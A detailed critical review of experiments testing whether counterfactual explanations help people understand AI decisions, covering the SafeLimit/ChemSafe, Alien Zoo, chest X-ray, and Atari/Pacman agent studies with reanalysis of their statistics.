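Later papers give conflicting accounts of this study's results. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) lists it among studies suggesting that counterfactuals help users predict what a system will do, although neither type of explanation significantly improved people's predictions. Warren and colleagues report this failure correctly, but elsewhere count the same rules as evidence in favor of causal explanations. The rules contained both a cause and a counterfactual, so we can't tell from the study which of them helped people name the deciding fact. Celar and Byrne also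 list an experiment by Lage and others. Going by Warren and colleagues' description, it gave people general rules and asked whether a change to the input would change the output, so it tested whether people could answer counterfactual questions, not whether counterfactual explanations helped them.

### Four explanations from 2009

Lim, Dey and Avrahami published the oldest of these experiments in 2009 as *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. Over 200 people saw examples of a system's behavior, with or without explanations, and then took a test of their understanding. The explanations covered why the system did something, why it did not do something else, how to get a particular output, or what it would do if the inputs were different.

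Warren and colleagues treat "what if" explanations as counterfactual, while *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* treats "why not" explanations that way. "How to" explanations arguably qualify too, since they show which inputs would produce a different output. Both papers report that all four types of explanation beat no explanation, and that the type each calls counterfactual did no better than the others.

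According to the original abstract, people who learned why the system had acted understood it better and trusted it more, while those who learned why it had not acted otherwise understood it less well but still performed adequately. Van der Waa and colleagues summarize the study in the same way. If "why not" is the counterfactual explanation, the study is evidence that people learn more from causal explanations, rather than evidence of a tie.

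### When people already know the subject

Celar and Byrne ran four experiments based on the SafeLimit app. They report 731 participants in their abstract, though the groups in the paper add up to 720. This time they compared only counterfactual and causal explanations, with no control group. They removed the extra number that the counterfactuals had contained in the earlier study. One group now read that Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", and the other read that she was under it "because she drank few units of alcohol". Participants read 16 explained cases, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then answered 16 new cases on their own. All the cases were close to the limit.

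Half of the participants used a different app, ChemSafe, which classified chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. Celar and Byrne relabeled the features of the drink-driving cases with terms such as pH and exposure duration, but kept the numbers and the logic. Any difference between the apps should therefore come from what people already knew or believed about alcohol.

In two experiments, people predicted the app's decision. In the other two, they imagined that the table described them and said whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. For each task, one experiment used a correct app and the other used an app whose decisions and explanations were all the reverse of the truth. Accuracy means agreement with the app, even when the app was wrong.

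| Task | App | People | Accuracy, alcohol | Accuracy, chemicals | Counterfactual or causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | Correct | 177 | 66% | 56% | No significant difference (*p* = .71) |
| Decide for oneself | Correct | 173 | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual better (*p* = .03) |
| Predict the app | Reversed | 184 | 42% | 52% | No significant difference (*p* = .69) |
| Decide for oneself | Reversed | 186 | 43% | 53% | No significant difference (*p* = .36) |

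When people predicted the decisions of a correct app, they rated counterfactuals as clearly more helpful than causal explanations but learned no more from them. The preference was weaker in the experiment on people's own decisions (*p* = .068) and not significant when the app was wrong. Whether the subject was alcohol or chemicals also made little difference. People who knew something about the subject did not find counterfactuals more useful, relative to causal explanations, than people who didn't.

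Knowledge of the subject made a much bigger difference than the type of explanation. When the app's decisions were correct, people rated the explanations as more helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and their answers about alcohol were more accurate. When its decisions were reversed, people rated the explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and their answers about alcohol were less accurate. They could tell the app was wrong when it put a heavy drinker under the limit, but they had no way to tell when it was wrong about a chemical.

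Each question had only two possible answers, so someone who agreed with the reversed app 42 percent of the time agreed with the correct formula 58 percent of the time. People's predictions about alcohol therefore matched the formula in 66 percent of cases after 16 correct examples and in 58 percent after 16 reversed ones, a difference of just 8 points. For chemicals the figures were 56 and 48 percent, also a difference of 8 points. The comparison is rough because different people took part in each experiment, but it suggests that people learned little from the examples and that most of the advantage on alcohol came from what they already knew. With so little learning, one type of explanation could hardly have beaten the other by much.

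The experiment with the reversed app also shows that a prediction test can measure what people believe the correct answer is, rather than how well they understand the system. Participants had to predict the app's decisions after watching it get every case wrong, so they could have scored well by answering the opposite of what they believed. Most of them assumed that the app would be right next time, and they felt more confident about alcohol than about chemicals even though they did worse on it. Celar and Byrne suggest that users assume a system is meant to give the correct answer and is able to. Hase and Bansal's precaution of testing people on equal numbers of cases that the model gets right and wrong therefore seems sensible. As Celar and Byrne say, a system that is always wrong is an extreme case, and people might respond differently to occasional errors.

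In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) also found that the effect of explanations depends on how much people know about the subject. They compared four types of explanation, including counterfactuals, on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, which people feel they know something about, and predicting which kind of forest covers a piece of land, which they mostly don't. They tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it when it deserved trust. On forest cover, many of the explanations did none of these. On reoffending, scores showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction did best, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model appropriately.

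In *"That's (Not) the Output I Expected!"*, Riveiro and Thill (2021) tested whether counterfactuals help when a system surprises people, who then have a definite alternative in mind and want to know why it didn't happen. The study had about 180 participants and used a system that sorted texts into categories. Explanations of why the system chose its category worked well when people expected that choice. When they didn't, neither these explanations nor counterfactual ones were adequate, although the counterfactuals seemed to contain some of what people needed. This fits the finding that people didn't prefer counterfactuals when SafeLimit was wrong. If a decision looks mistaken, either type of explanation may only describe the mistake.

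### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

Counterfactuals beat causal explanations in only one of the four experiments, when people decided for themselves whether to drive or handle a chemical and the app was correct. Celar and Byrne think this is because people normally use counterfactuals for their own purposes. Someone who thinks "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" is preparing to study more. On this view, the imagined case in a counterfactual gives people extra information, which they use when making their own choice but not when predicting somebody else's.

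The results are compatible with counterfactuals having the same small effect on both tasks, so there may be no difference to explain. The published test statistics imply that counterfactual readers were ahead by about 0.33 standard deviations when people decided for themselves, and that the groups were within about 0.06 of each other when people predicted what the app would do. The advantage was therefore about 0.27 or 0.39 larger for people's own decisions, depending on which group was slightly ahead in the prediction task. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.42 either way.

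The two samples also differed. The average age was 25 in the prediction experiment and 36 in the decision experiment. Celar and Byrne excluded 49 people from the decision experiment for having strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink. This was reasonable because such people might refuse to drive in every case. But the researchers asked about these views at the end, after people had read the explanations, and didn't exclude anyone for such views in the prediction experiment.

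The advantage is less impressive when the answers are split by the app's verdict. People who read counterfactual explanations were about 15 percentage points more accurate when the verdict was "under the limit" or "safe", but about 8 points less accurate when it was "over the limit" or "unsafe". The overall gain is half the difference, or roughly 3.5 points, which is about half a question out of 16.

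An accurate answer meant going ahead in a safe case and refusing in an unsafe one, so the counterfactual readers were more willing to go ahead in both, by an average of about 12 points. This effect is much larger than the gain in accuracy, and it is a concern in an app about drink-driving. It might also account for part of the gain. A person who refuses every time scores 50 percent, so a group with fewer such people can have a higher average even if nobody understands the app any better.

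Celar and Byrne interpret the same figures differently. They point out that a counterfactual mentions the bad outcome when the real one was good ("would have been over the limit"), while a causal explanation mentions it when the real outcome was bad. Each type of explanation was more useful when it mentioned the bad outcome, perhaps because danger gets people's attention. If so, the benefit would come from the words "over the limit" rather than from the counterfactual form. The practical advice would then be to use counterfactuals for approvals and causal explanations for refusals, which is the opposite of the usual loan example.

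The experiment with the reversed app also tests whether making a personal decision is enough to bring out the benefits of counterfactuals. ChemSafe is fictional, so participants had no facts about chemicals that could contradict its reversed decisions. For ChemSafe users, deciding for themselves was therefore much the same task with a reversed app as with a correct one, and counterfactuals should have helped if a personal decision were enough. But counterfactuals gave no significant advantage overall, and there was no sign that their effect differed between the chemical and alcohol groups (*p* = .99). This result counts against the idea, though not decisively, because each chemical group had only 47 people and a phrase like "exposure duration" may suggest which way the answer should go.

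In the decision task, agreement with the app also depends on caution and reliance, not just understanding. A participant who understands the app perfectly and sees that it would put her just under the limit may still prefer not to drive, and the experiment would count this as an error. The decision was also not very personal, because participants had to imagine a weight and gender that might not be theirs, and nothing happened to them if they chose badly. To find out whether the task affects the results, researchers would need to randomly assign people from a single sample to predict or to decide, and ask those who decide whether they think the app would put them over the limit.

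### Better than nothing, and better than the alternatives

The claim that counterfactuals are better than no explanation rests mainly on studies of the drink-driving app. The benefit there was real but small, fewer than two extra correct answers in every 40, and it reappeared in the 2023 follow-up. Lim, Dey and Avrahami's results also support the claim if "why not" explanations count as counterfactuals. The insulin study found no improvement in predictions, but it was too small to be strong evidence against an effect of this size, and its rules did help people name the deciding fact. Celar and Byrne's experiments don't test the claim because they had no control group. Counterfactuals therefore probably help people a little on tasks like these. It is much less certain that they would help with a less familiar subject than drinking and driving, because none of these studies found a clear gain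 over no explanation with a system like ChemSafe.

There is less support for the claim that counterfactuals beat other explanations. For predicting a system's decisions, none of these experiments found a significant advantage over causal explanations, and the 2009 study may have found a disadvantage. In the prediction experiment with the correct app, the margin of error rules out an advantage of more than about 0.35 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. This is a tighter limit than the first drink-driving study provided. For people's own decisions, one result favors counterfactuals, but it has the problems just described, and an experiment with a reversed app did not repeat it.

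Causal explanations were a fairly weak baseline for judging counterfactual ones. In the SafeLimit studies, they pointed to one fact about one person, which the reader could already see in the table. A participant in the insulin study asked for the rules the software followed. None of the SafeLimit or ChemSafe experiments gave any group the rules, so they don't show whether a plain description of how the app works would have taught people more than either type of explanation.

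## Experiments in which people learn the rule by playing a game

In Celar and Byrne's experiments, people's answers depended more on what they already believed about alcohol than on the type of explanation they read. Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer of Bielefeld University avoided this by inventing a subject that nobody has beliefs about, in an online game called the Alien Zoo. They describe the game in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (2023) and have used it in three studies. Players also choose the inputs themselves, whereas participants in the drink-driving and insulin studies went through cases that the researchers had picked.

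### Feeding the aliens

In each of 12 rounds, the player chooses what to feed a herd of aliens called shubs. She can pick up to six leaves from each of five plants, which differ only in color. A machine-learning model then calculates how much the herd grows or shrinks. After every second round, she sees a summary of her last two diets and their results. In the counterfactual group, the summary also shows, for each diet, a similar one that would have done better. The best players win a small bonus.

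The model is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that software learned from artificial data. In the simpler version of the game, the herd grows faster with each leaf of plant 2, up to five leaves, but only if the diet also includes one or two leaves of plant 4. The other three plants make no difference. In the harder version, the diet must also include at least four leaves of plant 5. A player choosing at random would meet the plant 4 condition about 29 percent of the time and both conditions 12 percent of the time.

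Suppose a player of the simpler version picks three leaves of every plant. This is too much of plant 4, so the herd shrinks, and the feedback might show her the same diet with only two leaves of plant 4. The software finds this diet with a formula much like that of Wachter and colleagues, so these studies test computed counterfactuals, not just ones a researcher wrote.

Nobody knows what shubs eat, so players can't use prior knowledge to do well. They might still assume that more food is better, so Kuhl and colleagues made the benefit of plant 2 disappear at six leaves. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), another study of explanations, had people diagnose imaginary aliens so that prior knowledge wouldn't help them.

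The invented subject also removes some of what makes real explanations difficult. Players can change the amount of any plant without affecting the others, but a bank customer can't get younger, and a change in her income would also affect her savings. Every feature is a number of leaves, so researchers can't use the game to compare categorical features with continuous ones. Players also have very little at stake. And because they don't know what a normal alien diet looks like, they can't tell when a counterfactual is unrealistic, whereas a loan applicant often could.

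### Better diets compared with no explanation

In March 2022, Kuhl and colleagues ran the harder and simpler versions as two separate experiments, with 45 online workers in each. The control group saw only the summary of their own diets. After excluding people who seemed inattentive, the researchers analyzed data from 39 players of the harder version and 43 of the simpler one.

In the harder version, the counterfactual group was significantly ahead from round 9. Every player in the control group finished with two aliens, the smallest herd the game allows. In the simpler version some of the control group did better than that, but the counterfactual group was ahead from round 5. These are big differences. The test statistics imply gaps of at least 0.7 standard deviations from those rounds onward. (The published values of *d* are about twice as large, apparently because they leave out the variation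 between players.)

After the game, players said which plants were relevant and which were irrelevant. Each question covered all five plants, so guessing would give an average of 2.5 correct answers per question. Players also rated the feedback from 1 to 5.

| | Harder, control | Harder, counterfactual | Simpler, control | Simpler, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant plants (of 5) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
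| Irrelevant plants (of 5) | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Feedback was helpful | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Feedback was usable | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The counterfactual group clearly did better than the control group on both knowledge questions in the harder version, but not in the simpler one. Even the result in the harder version is less impressive than it looks, because the control group did worse than guessing when asked to tick the relevant plants. It averaged 1.9 out of 5, and guessing would average 2.5. The published standard error implies that 17 of the 19 control players scored exactly 2, which is the score for ticking nothing, since two of the five plants were irrelevant. Most of the control group had probably given up on the question. The counterfactual group averaged 3.0, only half a point better than guessing, with a standard error of 0.29.

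This matters because a player can get a high score without learning the rule. Someone told that two leaves of plant 4 would have been better can enter that diet in the next round, copy the next suggestion two rounds later, and so on. Her herd will grow, but she may never notice that plant 4 was the problem.

Players of the simpler version seem to have learned part of the rule. Everyone in the counterfactual group correctly said that plant 2 was relevant, compared with 57 percent of the control group. Kuhl and colleagues point out that the overall knowledge score hides this difference. But the counterfactual group classified an average of only about 2.2 of the other four plants correctly, and the control group about 2.4, when guessing would give 2. The counterfactual group had therefore learned that plant 2 mattered, but apparently almost nothing else that they could state. There is little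 sign that they knew about plant 4, although the herd couldn't thrive without the right amount of it.

The questions are also limited because they cover which plants matter but not how. A player who knows that shubs need one or two leaves of plant 4 gets no more credit than one who thinks they need six. A better test would have been to show players new diets at the end and ask whether the herd would grow. People can act on knowledge they can't put into words, so the weak answers don't prove that the high scores came from copying.

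The comparison with the control group also somewhat favored counterfactuals, because each feedback screen showed the counterfactual group up to two extra diets and told them that these were better. Comparing them with a control group that saw two extra diets chosen at random, with their results, would show whether people benefit from the counterfactuals or just from more examples.

In both versions, the counterfactual group rated its feedback as more helpful and usable, as expected, since the control group was rating a list of its own choices. The groups didn't differ significantly in how useful they thought the feedback would be to other people. A few people in the control group reported inconsistencies in the feedback that couldn't have been there, so we should be cautious about these ratings.

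Kuhl and colleagues contrast their result with the insulin study and with Lim, Dey and Avrahami's 2009 experiment, which they read as showing no benefit from "what if" explanations. They think explanations helped more in the Alien Zoo because the game has a clear goal and people learn more by acting than by reading. That may be part of the reason, but players could also use the suggested diet directly as their next answer. Participants who had to predict decisions on new cases could not do this.

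### The closest diet or a realistic one

If closeness is the only test of plausibility, a counterfactual may be as odd as a house with 2.312 rooms. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* describes a rival view that a plausible counterfactual must be representative of the data.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation. One group of players saw the closest diet that would have done better. The other group saw the closest better diet from the model's training data. The researchers called these diets plausible and expected them to teach people more by giving them a better picture of the data.

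The opposite happened in rounds 11 and 12, when the closest group had significantly larger herds (*p* = .012 and *p* < .001, respectively). The groups did not differ significantly in earlier rounds or on average over the whole game (*p* = .112). Of the 100 people recruited, 74 were left after quality checks, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

A few very successful players could have produced this result, because the model's output in this study multiplied the herd by anything from 0 to 2, whereas in the other studies it added or removed up to 10 aliens. Someone who doubled a herd of 10 in each of the last eight rounds would finish with 2,560 aliens, while someone who increased it by half each time would finish with about 256. Kuhl and colleagues later switched to addition for this reason. The statistical model also assumed that herd sizes varied about equally in every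 round, although everyone started with 10 aliens and herd sizes could only diverge from there. This makes the late differences look more certain than they are. Comparing the median herd sizes would be more convincing.

The answers to the knowledge questions give no evidence that the closest group learned more. The closest group scored 2.9 on relevant plants and 3.1 on irrelevant ones, while the plausible group scored 3.2 on both, and neither difference was significant. If anything, the plausible group did slightly better, because it scored above chance on both questions and the closest group did so only on irrelevant plants. The two groups rated the feedback almost identically.

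If the advantage in the game is real, it has several possible explanations. Kuhl and colleagues note that psychologists and philosophers often treat an imagined event as plausible if it is similar to what really happened. By this standard, the closest diets were more plausible. Novices also had no idea which alien diets were common, so they learned nothing from knowing that a diet came from the data. Narrowly missing a better result may have motivated people to improve, and the larger changes in the diets taken from the data may have been harder to take in.

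A small change also makes it easier to see what went wrong. In this version, the diet needed either one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. Suppose a player picks three leaves of every plant. The closest counterfactual might add one leaf of plant 5, so she can tell that plant 5 made the difference. If that diet isn't in the training data, the plausible counterfactual might also add a leaf of plant 1 and remove one of plant 3, so she couldn't tell which of the three changes mattered.

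However, the experiment was not a good test of plausibility as lenders or doctors would understand it. Kuhl and colleagues generated every possible diet, all equally common, and then kept a sample of at most a third so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. The diets they removed were just as realistic, so the plausible group got larger changes without getting more realistic ones. In loan data, a restriction to real cases would help applicants by excluding unrealistic suggestions, such as being 20 years old with 15 years in the same job. The experiment shows a possible drawback of requiring plausibility, but it couldn't have shown this benefit.

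We also can't assume that users want the rule. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) reports an exploratory survey that found no universal preference for any method, regardless of how much it accounted for plausibility.

### How to do better, or how it could have been worse

All the counterfactuals so far have described better diets. Psychologists call these upward counterfactuals. Downward counterfactuals describe how things could have been worse. Evidence from psychology suggests that upward counterfactuals prepare people to act differently next time. Downward ones may make people feel relieved, and therefore complacent, or alarm them into making more effort.

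Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, recruited 161 people to play the simpler version of the game with upward, downward or mixed feedback, or with no explanation. The mixed group saw one better and one worse diet on each feedback screen.

| | Upward | Downward | Mixed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players in the game analysis | 39 | 38 | 41 | 40 |
| Plants classified correctly (of 10) | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
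| Usability score (maximum 1) | 0.756 | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.760 |

The upward group's herds were significantly larger than the control group's from round 4, the downward group's from round 7, and the mixed group's from round 8. The mixed group beat the control group in the last five rounds and the downward group in the last two. Downward feedback was not detectably better than no explanation.

By round 4, the upward group had seen only one feedback screen, with two suggested diets. Players could copy a better diet from it but could hardly work out a rule involving two plants, so the early lead probably came from copying. The lead would then tend to last, because the score adds up over the game. A player who finds the perfect diet six rounds before another could easily finish with 60 more aliens, even if both end the game with that diet. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that the game rewards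 early discovery.

On the knowledge questions, now combined into a score out of 10, only the upward and downward groups differed significantly (*p* = .028). Compared with the score of 5 expected from guessing, the upward group's score showed that it had learned something about the plants, while the downward group had learned very little.

The control group's average of 6.7 is misleading because the analysis left out people who answered "I do not know", as many in that group did. With so few players, an average of exactly 6.7 requires a multiple of ten people, and the large standard error suggests that only 10 or 20 of the original 40 were counted. These were presumably the ones who knew most. The simpler version in the 2022 study used the same model, and its paper doesn't mention leaving out such answers. There, scores on the two knowledge questions add up to 6.0 for the counterfactual group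 and 5.9 for the control group. Neither study therefore shows that upward counterfactuals improve people's explicit knowledge of this version of the game compared with no explanation.

The usability scores did not differ significantly (*p* = .147), even between the upward and control groups. In the 2022 study, players had rated counterfactual feedback as more helpful and usable than a plain summary. The results may differ because the later score averages those ratings with others, such as whether people understood the feedback, on which a plain summary does well.

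Kuhl and colleagues think the upward group did best because of regulatory fit, the match between the feedback and the player's goal. Players wanted the herd to grow, and upward feedback was about making it grow. According to the theory, this match makes people more motivated and persistent. In the 2023 AIhub interview *Counterfactuals in explainable AI*, Kuhl suggests that the mixed group came in between because half of its feedback fitted the goal.

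This is plausible, but the study didn't measure motivation, and the usability scores don't suggest that the upward group had a better experience. A simpler explanation is that upward feedback was more useful, because it gave players a better diet to try. Downward feedback gave them a diet to avoid, and most diets in this game were bad anyway. The mixed group got half as many useful suggestions, so this explanation also predicts that it would come in between. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show everyone the same pair of diets with their results and vary only the wording, telling some players that the first was better and others that the second was worse. If regulatory fit is responsible, the first wording should still work better.

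Celar and Byrne found almost the reverse. When people decided whether to drive or handle a chemical, explanations that mentioned the bad outcome seemed to help more. But their participants had to judge new cases as safe or unsafe, and couldn't copy an answer from the explanation. They may also have cared more about avoiding danger than about doing well, in which case regulatory fit would predict both results. Kuhl and colleagues suggest another possibility, that players didn't care enough about giving imaginary aliens a bad diet to regret it.

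### Repeating the studies

Players given upward counterfactuals have now done better than players given no explanation in three samples, the last from a different recruitment site. This is the best-supported result from the Alien Zoo, at least for game scores. But the same three researchers ran all the studies, and there appears to be no independent replication up to 2026, even though they have published their code and data. Nobody, including the original researchers, seems to have repeated the comparison of closest and plausible counterfactuals or the one of upward and downward feedback. Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) used another game-like task in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, but to study the effect of letting users give feedback. Kuhl said in 2023 that it was still unclear whether the results would generalize, and that she planned to try more realistic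 settings.

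## Experiments with image classifiers and game-playing agents

The experiments so far used a few features that a person can read off a table or count in leaves. A picture has thousands of pixels, which makes it harder to produce a counterfactual that people can use. The smallest change that flips an image classifier's answer may be scattered across the picture and too faint to see, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* points out that such a counterfactual means nothing to a person. Many researchers therefore try to change parts of the picture that people recognize, such as a bird's beak or a shadow on a lung.

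### Altered pictures, heat maps and plain examples

Studies of image classifiers usually compare counterfactuals with heat maps, a form of feature importance that colors the parts of the picture that counted most. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared the two using a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained a second network to alter an X-ray so that the classifier's label changed from healthy to diseased, or the reverse. The 118 participants were not medical experts. Those who saw the altered X-rays understood the classifier significantly better than those who saw either of two kinds of heat map, and they were also more satisfied and trusted it more. This makes sense because a heat map only shows a layperson where to look, while an altered X-ray shows what would have changed the classifier's decision.

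The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the pictures helped. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) made a tougher comparison in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They generated pictures of imaginary animals, which let them control how strongly attributes such as color were linked to the right answer, and asked 240 participants which attributes the classifier relied on. One group saw counterfactual pictures, another saw explanations built from visual concepts found inside the network, and a third saw only ordinary pictures with the classifier's outputs. The ordinary pictures worked better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals overall, though the counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

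Ordinary pictures shown with the model's outputs take almost no effort to produce and are close to what a control group without explanations sees. Counterfactual pictures may therefore be better than heat maps without being much better than a good selection of examples. This would explain both results, but it is only a guess because the two studies used different images and questions.

Older image studies don't settle whether counterfactual explanations improve understanding. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* reviews three of them and finds serious problems in two. Goyal and others highlighted the regions of a bird photograph that would have to change for the classifier to name another species. Accuracy was 77.8 percent with these counterfactual regions, 74.3 percent with ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1 percent with no explanation, but there were only 26 participants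 and the differences were not significant by the usual standard. The study was also an exercise in machine teaching, using a model to teach people a task, so good scores don't necessarily show that people understood the model. Akula and others reported that their counterfactuals beat no explanation by 30 to 40 percent. They split 60 laypeople and 20 experts into ten groups each, so their result for experts depends on two people answering five questions.

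Cai and others had a much bigger sample of 1,150 people. Participants drew everyday objects, such as an avocado, and a classifier guessed what they had drawn. Some then saw other people's drawings of avocados, while others saw similar-looking drawings of different things, such as pears or potatoes. The pears and potatoes are a kind of counterfactual, since they are similar cases with a different answer. When the classifier guessed wrong, people who saw other avocados rated their own understanding higher, but people who saw pears and potatoes did not. Cai and others thought the comparisons might have been too surprising. Another possibility, raised in the review, is that people didn't know which comparison mattered because they saw drawings from several classes at once.

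### Counterfactuals that people draw themselves

In all these studies, software chose the counterfactual, but *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* also reports an experiment in which people made their own. The researchers showed 42 participants handwritten digits that a neural network had misread and told them the mistake, for example that the program had labeled a 5 as a 3. Participants then edited the image with a digital pen and eraser to help the program label it correctly. In a pilot, five people did the same with doodles. The researchers also gave the misread images to four algorithms, including one based on the formula of Wachter and colleagues, and compared the results with the participants' edits.

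People made larger changes to the images than the algorithms did, and their versions were closer to a typical example of the correct digit. The researchers conclude that people find the algorithms' counterfactuals implausible and prefer ones that resemble a prototype.

The experiment doesn't really test which explanations people prefer to read, because nobody had to choose between them. Participants were asked to help the program, and the obvious way to help a program that has mistaken a 5 for a 3 is to draw a better 5. Even those asked for the smallest change needed had to guess how much was enough, because the tool apparently didn't show them how the program would label the edited digit, whereas an algorithm can check after every pixel. Large edits may therefore reflect caution rather than a view about what makes a good explanation.

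People might not learn more from prototypes, even if they do think in them. In the Alien Zoo, players who saw the closest better diet finished with larger herds than players who saw a better diet from the training data, although the evidence was weak. A direct test would be to show one group the human edits and another the algorithms' edits, then ask both to predict which new digits the network will misread.

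### How to make a counterfactual game state

Game-playing agents add another difficulty because they make decisions in sequence. These agents are programs trained by reinforcement learning. They try actions in a game or another environment, receive points when things go well, and gradually learn what to do in each situation. Nobody tells them how to play, so their strategies may surprise people.

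*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the video game Pacman in which an agent doesn't take the quickest route to a pill in the corner of the maze. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may never have learned the route. The counterfactual shows the same maze without the ghost, where the agent does take the quickest route. A person who compares the two pictures can see that the ghost caused the detour.

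Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, developed a way to produce such pictures for Atari games. Let $s$ be the current screen and $p$ the probabilities that the agent gives to each action, such as 80 percent for "move left" and 20 percent for "move right". One network, the encoder $E$, compresses the screen into a short list of numbers. Another, the generator $G$, learns to rebuild the screen from that list together with the probabilities, so that

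$$G(E(s),p)\approx s$$

If that were all, the generator would ignore $p$, because the compressed screen already contains everything it needs. Olson and colleagues therefore train a third network to guess $p$ from $E(s)$, and train the encoder to make it fail. The encoder learns to leave out whatever bears on the agent's choice, and the generator has to get that from $p$. To make a counterfactual, they keep $E(s)$ and swap in new probabilities $p'$ that favor another action:

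$$s'=G(E(s),p')$$

They start from the agent's own internal representation of the screen, adjust it in small steps toward the new action, "move right", and use the resulting probabilities. If they simply set "move right" to 100 percent, the agent might never produce such probabilities, and the picture could look unrealistic.

Huber and colleagues use a simpler method, related to the one for chest X-rays. They sort screens by the action the agent takes in them and train a network to translate a screen from one group to another, much as other software turns horses in photographs into zebras. The network must also be able to translate the new screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

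Neither method guarantees that the counterfactual is true. When Huber and colleagues fed the new screens back to the agents, the agents took the predicted action only 17 to 28 percent of the time with the older method, and 46 to 70 percent with the newer one. (Matthew Olson co-authored both papers, so this assessment does not come only from competing researchers.) Many of the explanations that participants read were therefore probably untrue of the agent. The drink-driving studies avoided this risk by using a known formula.

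### Spotting a faulty agent

Olson and colleagues tested whether their pictures would help people find a fault. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at rows of aliens. One agent played normally. The researchers hid the other agent's ship from it by masking that part of the screen, but it still played well enough that the fault was hard to notice.

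The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning, and about half were undergraduates. They played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. Then they said which agent had a malfunction, and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. Next, they went through 20 screens with explanations, ten per agent, and ticked the objects that each agent seemed to pay attention to. They saw a chart of their ticks and answered the original questions again.

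Half of the participants saw the generated counterfactuals. The others saw real screens from a collection of 25 million, each chosen as the closest match in which the agent had taken a different action. Both groups also saw a picture highlighting the differences between the two screens.

| | Generated screens (30 people) | Closest real screens (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty agent, before | 57% | 63% |
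| Found the faulty agent, after | 90% | 47% |
| Named the fault, before | 0% | 0% |
| Named the fault, after | 60% | 17% |

This is the largest benefit in any of these experiments. The paper's test for the rise from 57 to 90 percent treats the answers before and after as if they came from different people. A test for repeated answers from the same people would give a *p*-value between about .002 and .02, depending on how many switched from right to wrong, so the rise would still be significant. No group answered twice without explanations, but the group with real screens also answered twice and didn't improve. Its fall from 63 to 47 percent was not significant. Random guessing would identify both the agent and the fault 12.5 percent of the time, so the 17 percent in this group who got both right may have been guessing.

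The real screens did badly because the closest match was often not very close. Sometimes many aliens had appeared or disappeared, or the game had restarted. In some screens the ship had also moved, which hid the fault people were looking for. As in the Alien Zoo, requiring counterfactuals to come from real data may have made it harder to see which change mattered.

The generated screens looked slightly artificial. In a separate test, people rated their realism 4.0 out of 6 on average, compared with 5.0 for real screens and 1.9 for screens from a stripped-down version of the method. Olson and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual needn't look perfect to be useful, and their results support this.

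However, the task suited the explanations unusually well. The faulty agent's counterfactuals never moved the ship, so participants only had to notice which of four objects stayed in place in ten pictures. They didn't need to know what the agent would do next or whether the counterfactuals were true. Huber and colleagues think this is why a method that usually fails to change the agent's action could still reveal the fault.

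The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the counterfactual. People who saw generated screens most often said they had relied mostly on the highlights, and participants in both groups credited the chart of their own answers. Olson and colleagues also adjusted a setting for the faulty agent so its pictures would change more visibly. This was probably harmless, but it could have made the two agents' explanations look different for a reason unrelated to the fault.

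### Recognizing a strategy and choosing an agent

Huber and colleagues tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to do. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One could earn the most by eating ghosts while they were blue and vulnerable, another received points only for eating power pills, and the third received points for staying alive. Participants saw five typical situations for each agent, along with the action it took. They then selected up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They scored one point per agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones.

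The control group saw only the situations and scored 0.8. People who also saw counterfactuals from the newer method scored 1.65, a significant improvement (*p* = .001), and those who saw them from the older method scored 1.18. In the paper's discussion, the researchers say the older method also helped, but they had predicted that it would do harm and tested only for that. The published *p*-value implies about .09 for a two-sided test, so this benefit is uncertain. The evidence that the newer method is better than the older one is also fairly weak (*p* = .038 in a one-sided test).

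The exclusions favored the explanation groups. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group, and after exclusions 30 remained in the control group, 28 in the older-method group and 23 in the newer-method group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals. This couldn't apply to the control group, so it removed some of the least careful participants from the explanation groups only. That doesn't explain the whole result, because the newer-method group would still have averaged about 1.45 if all seven people excluded from it had scored 0.8.

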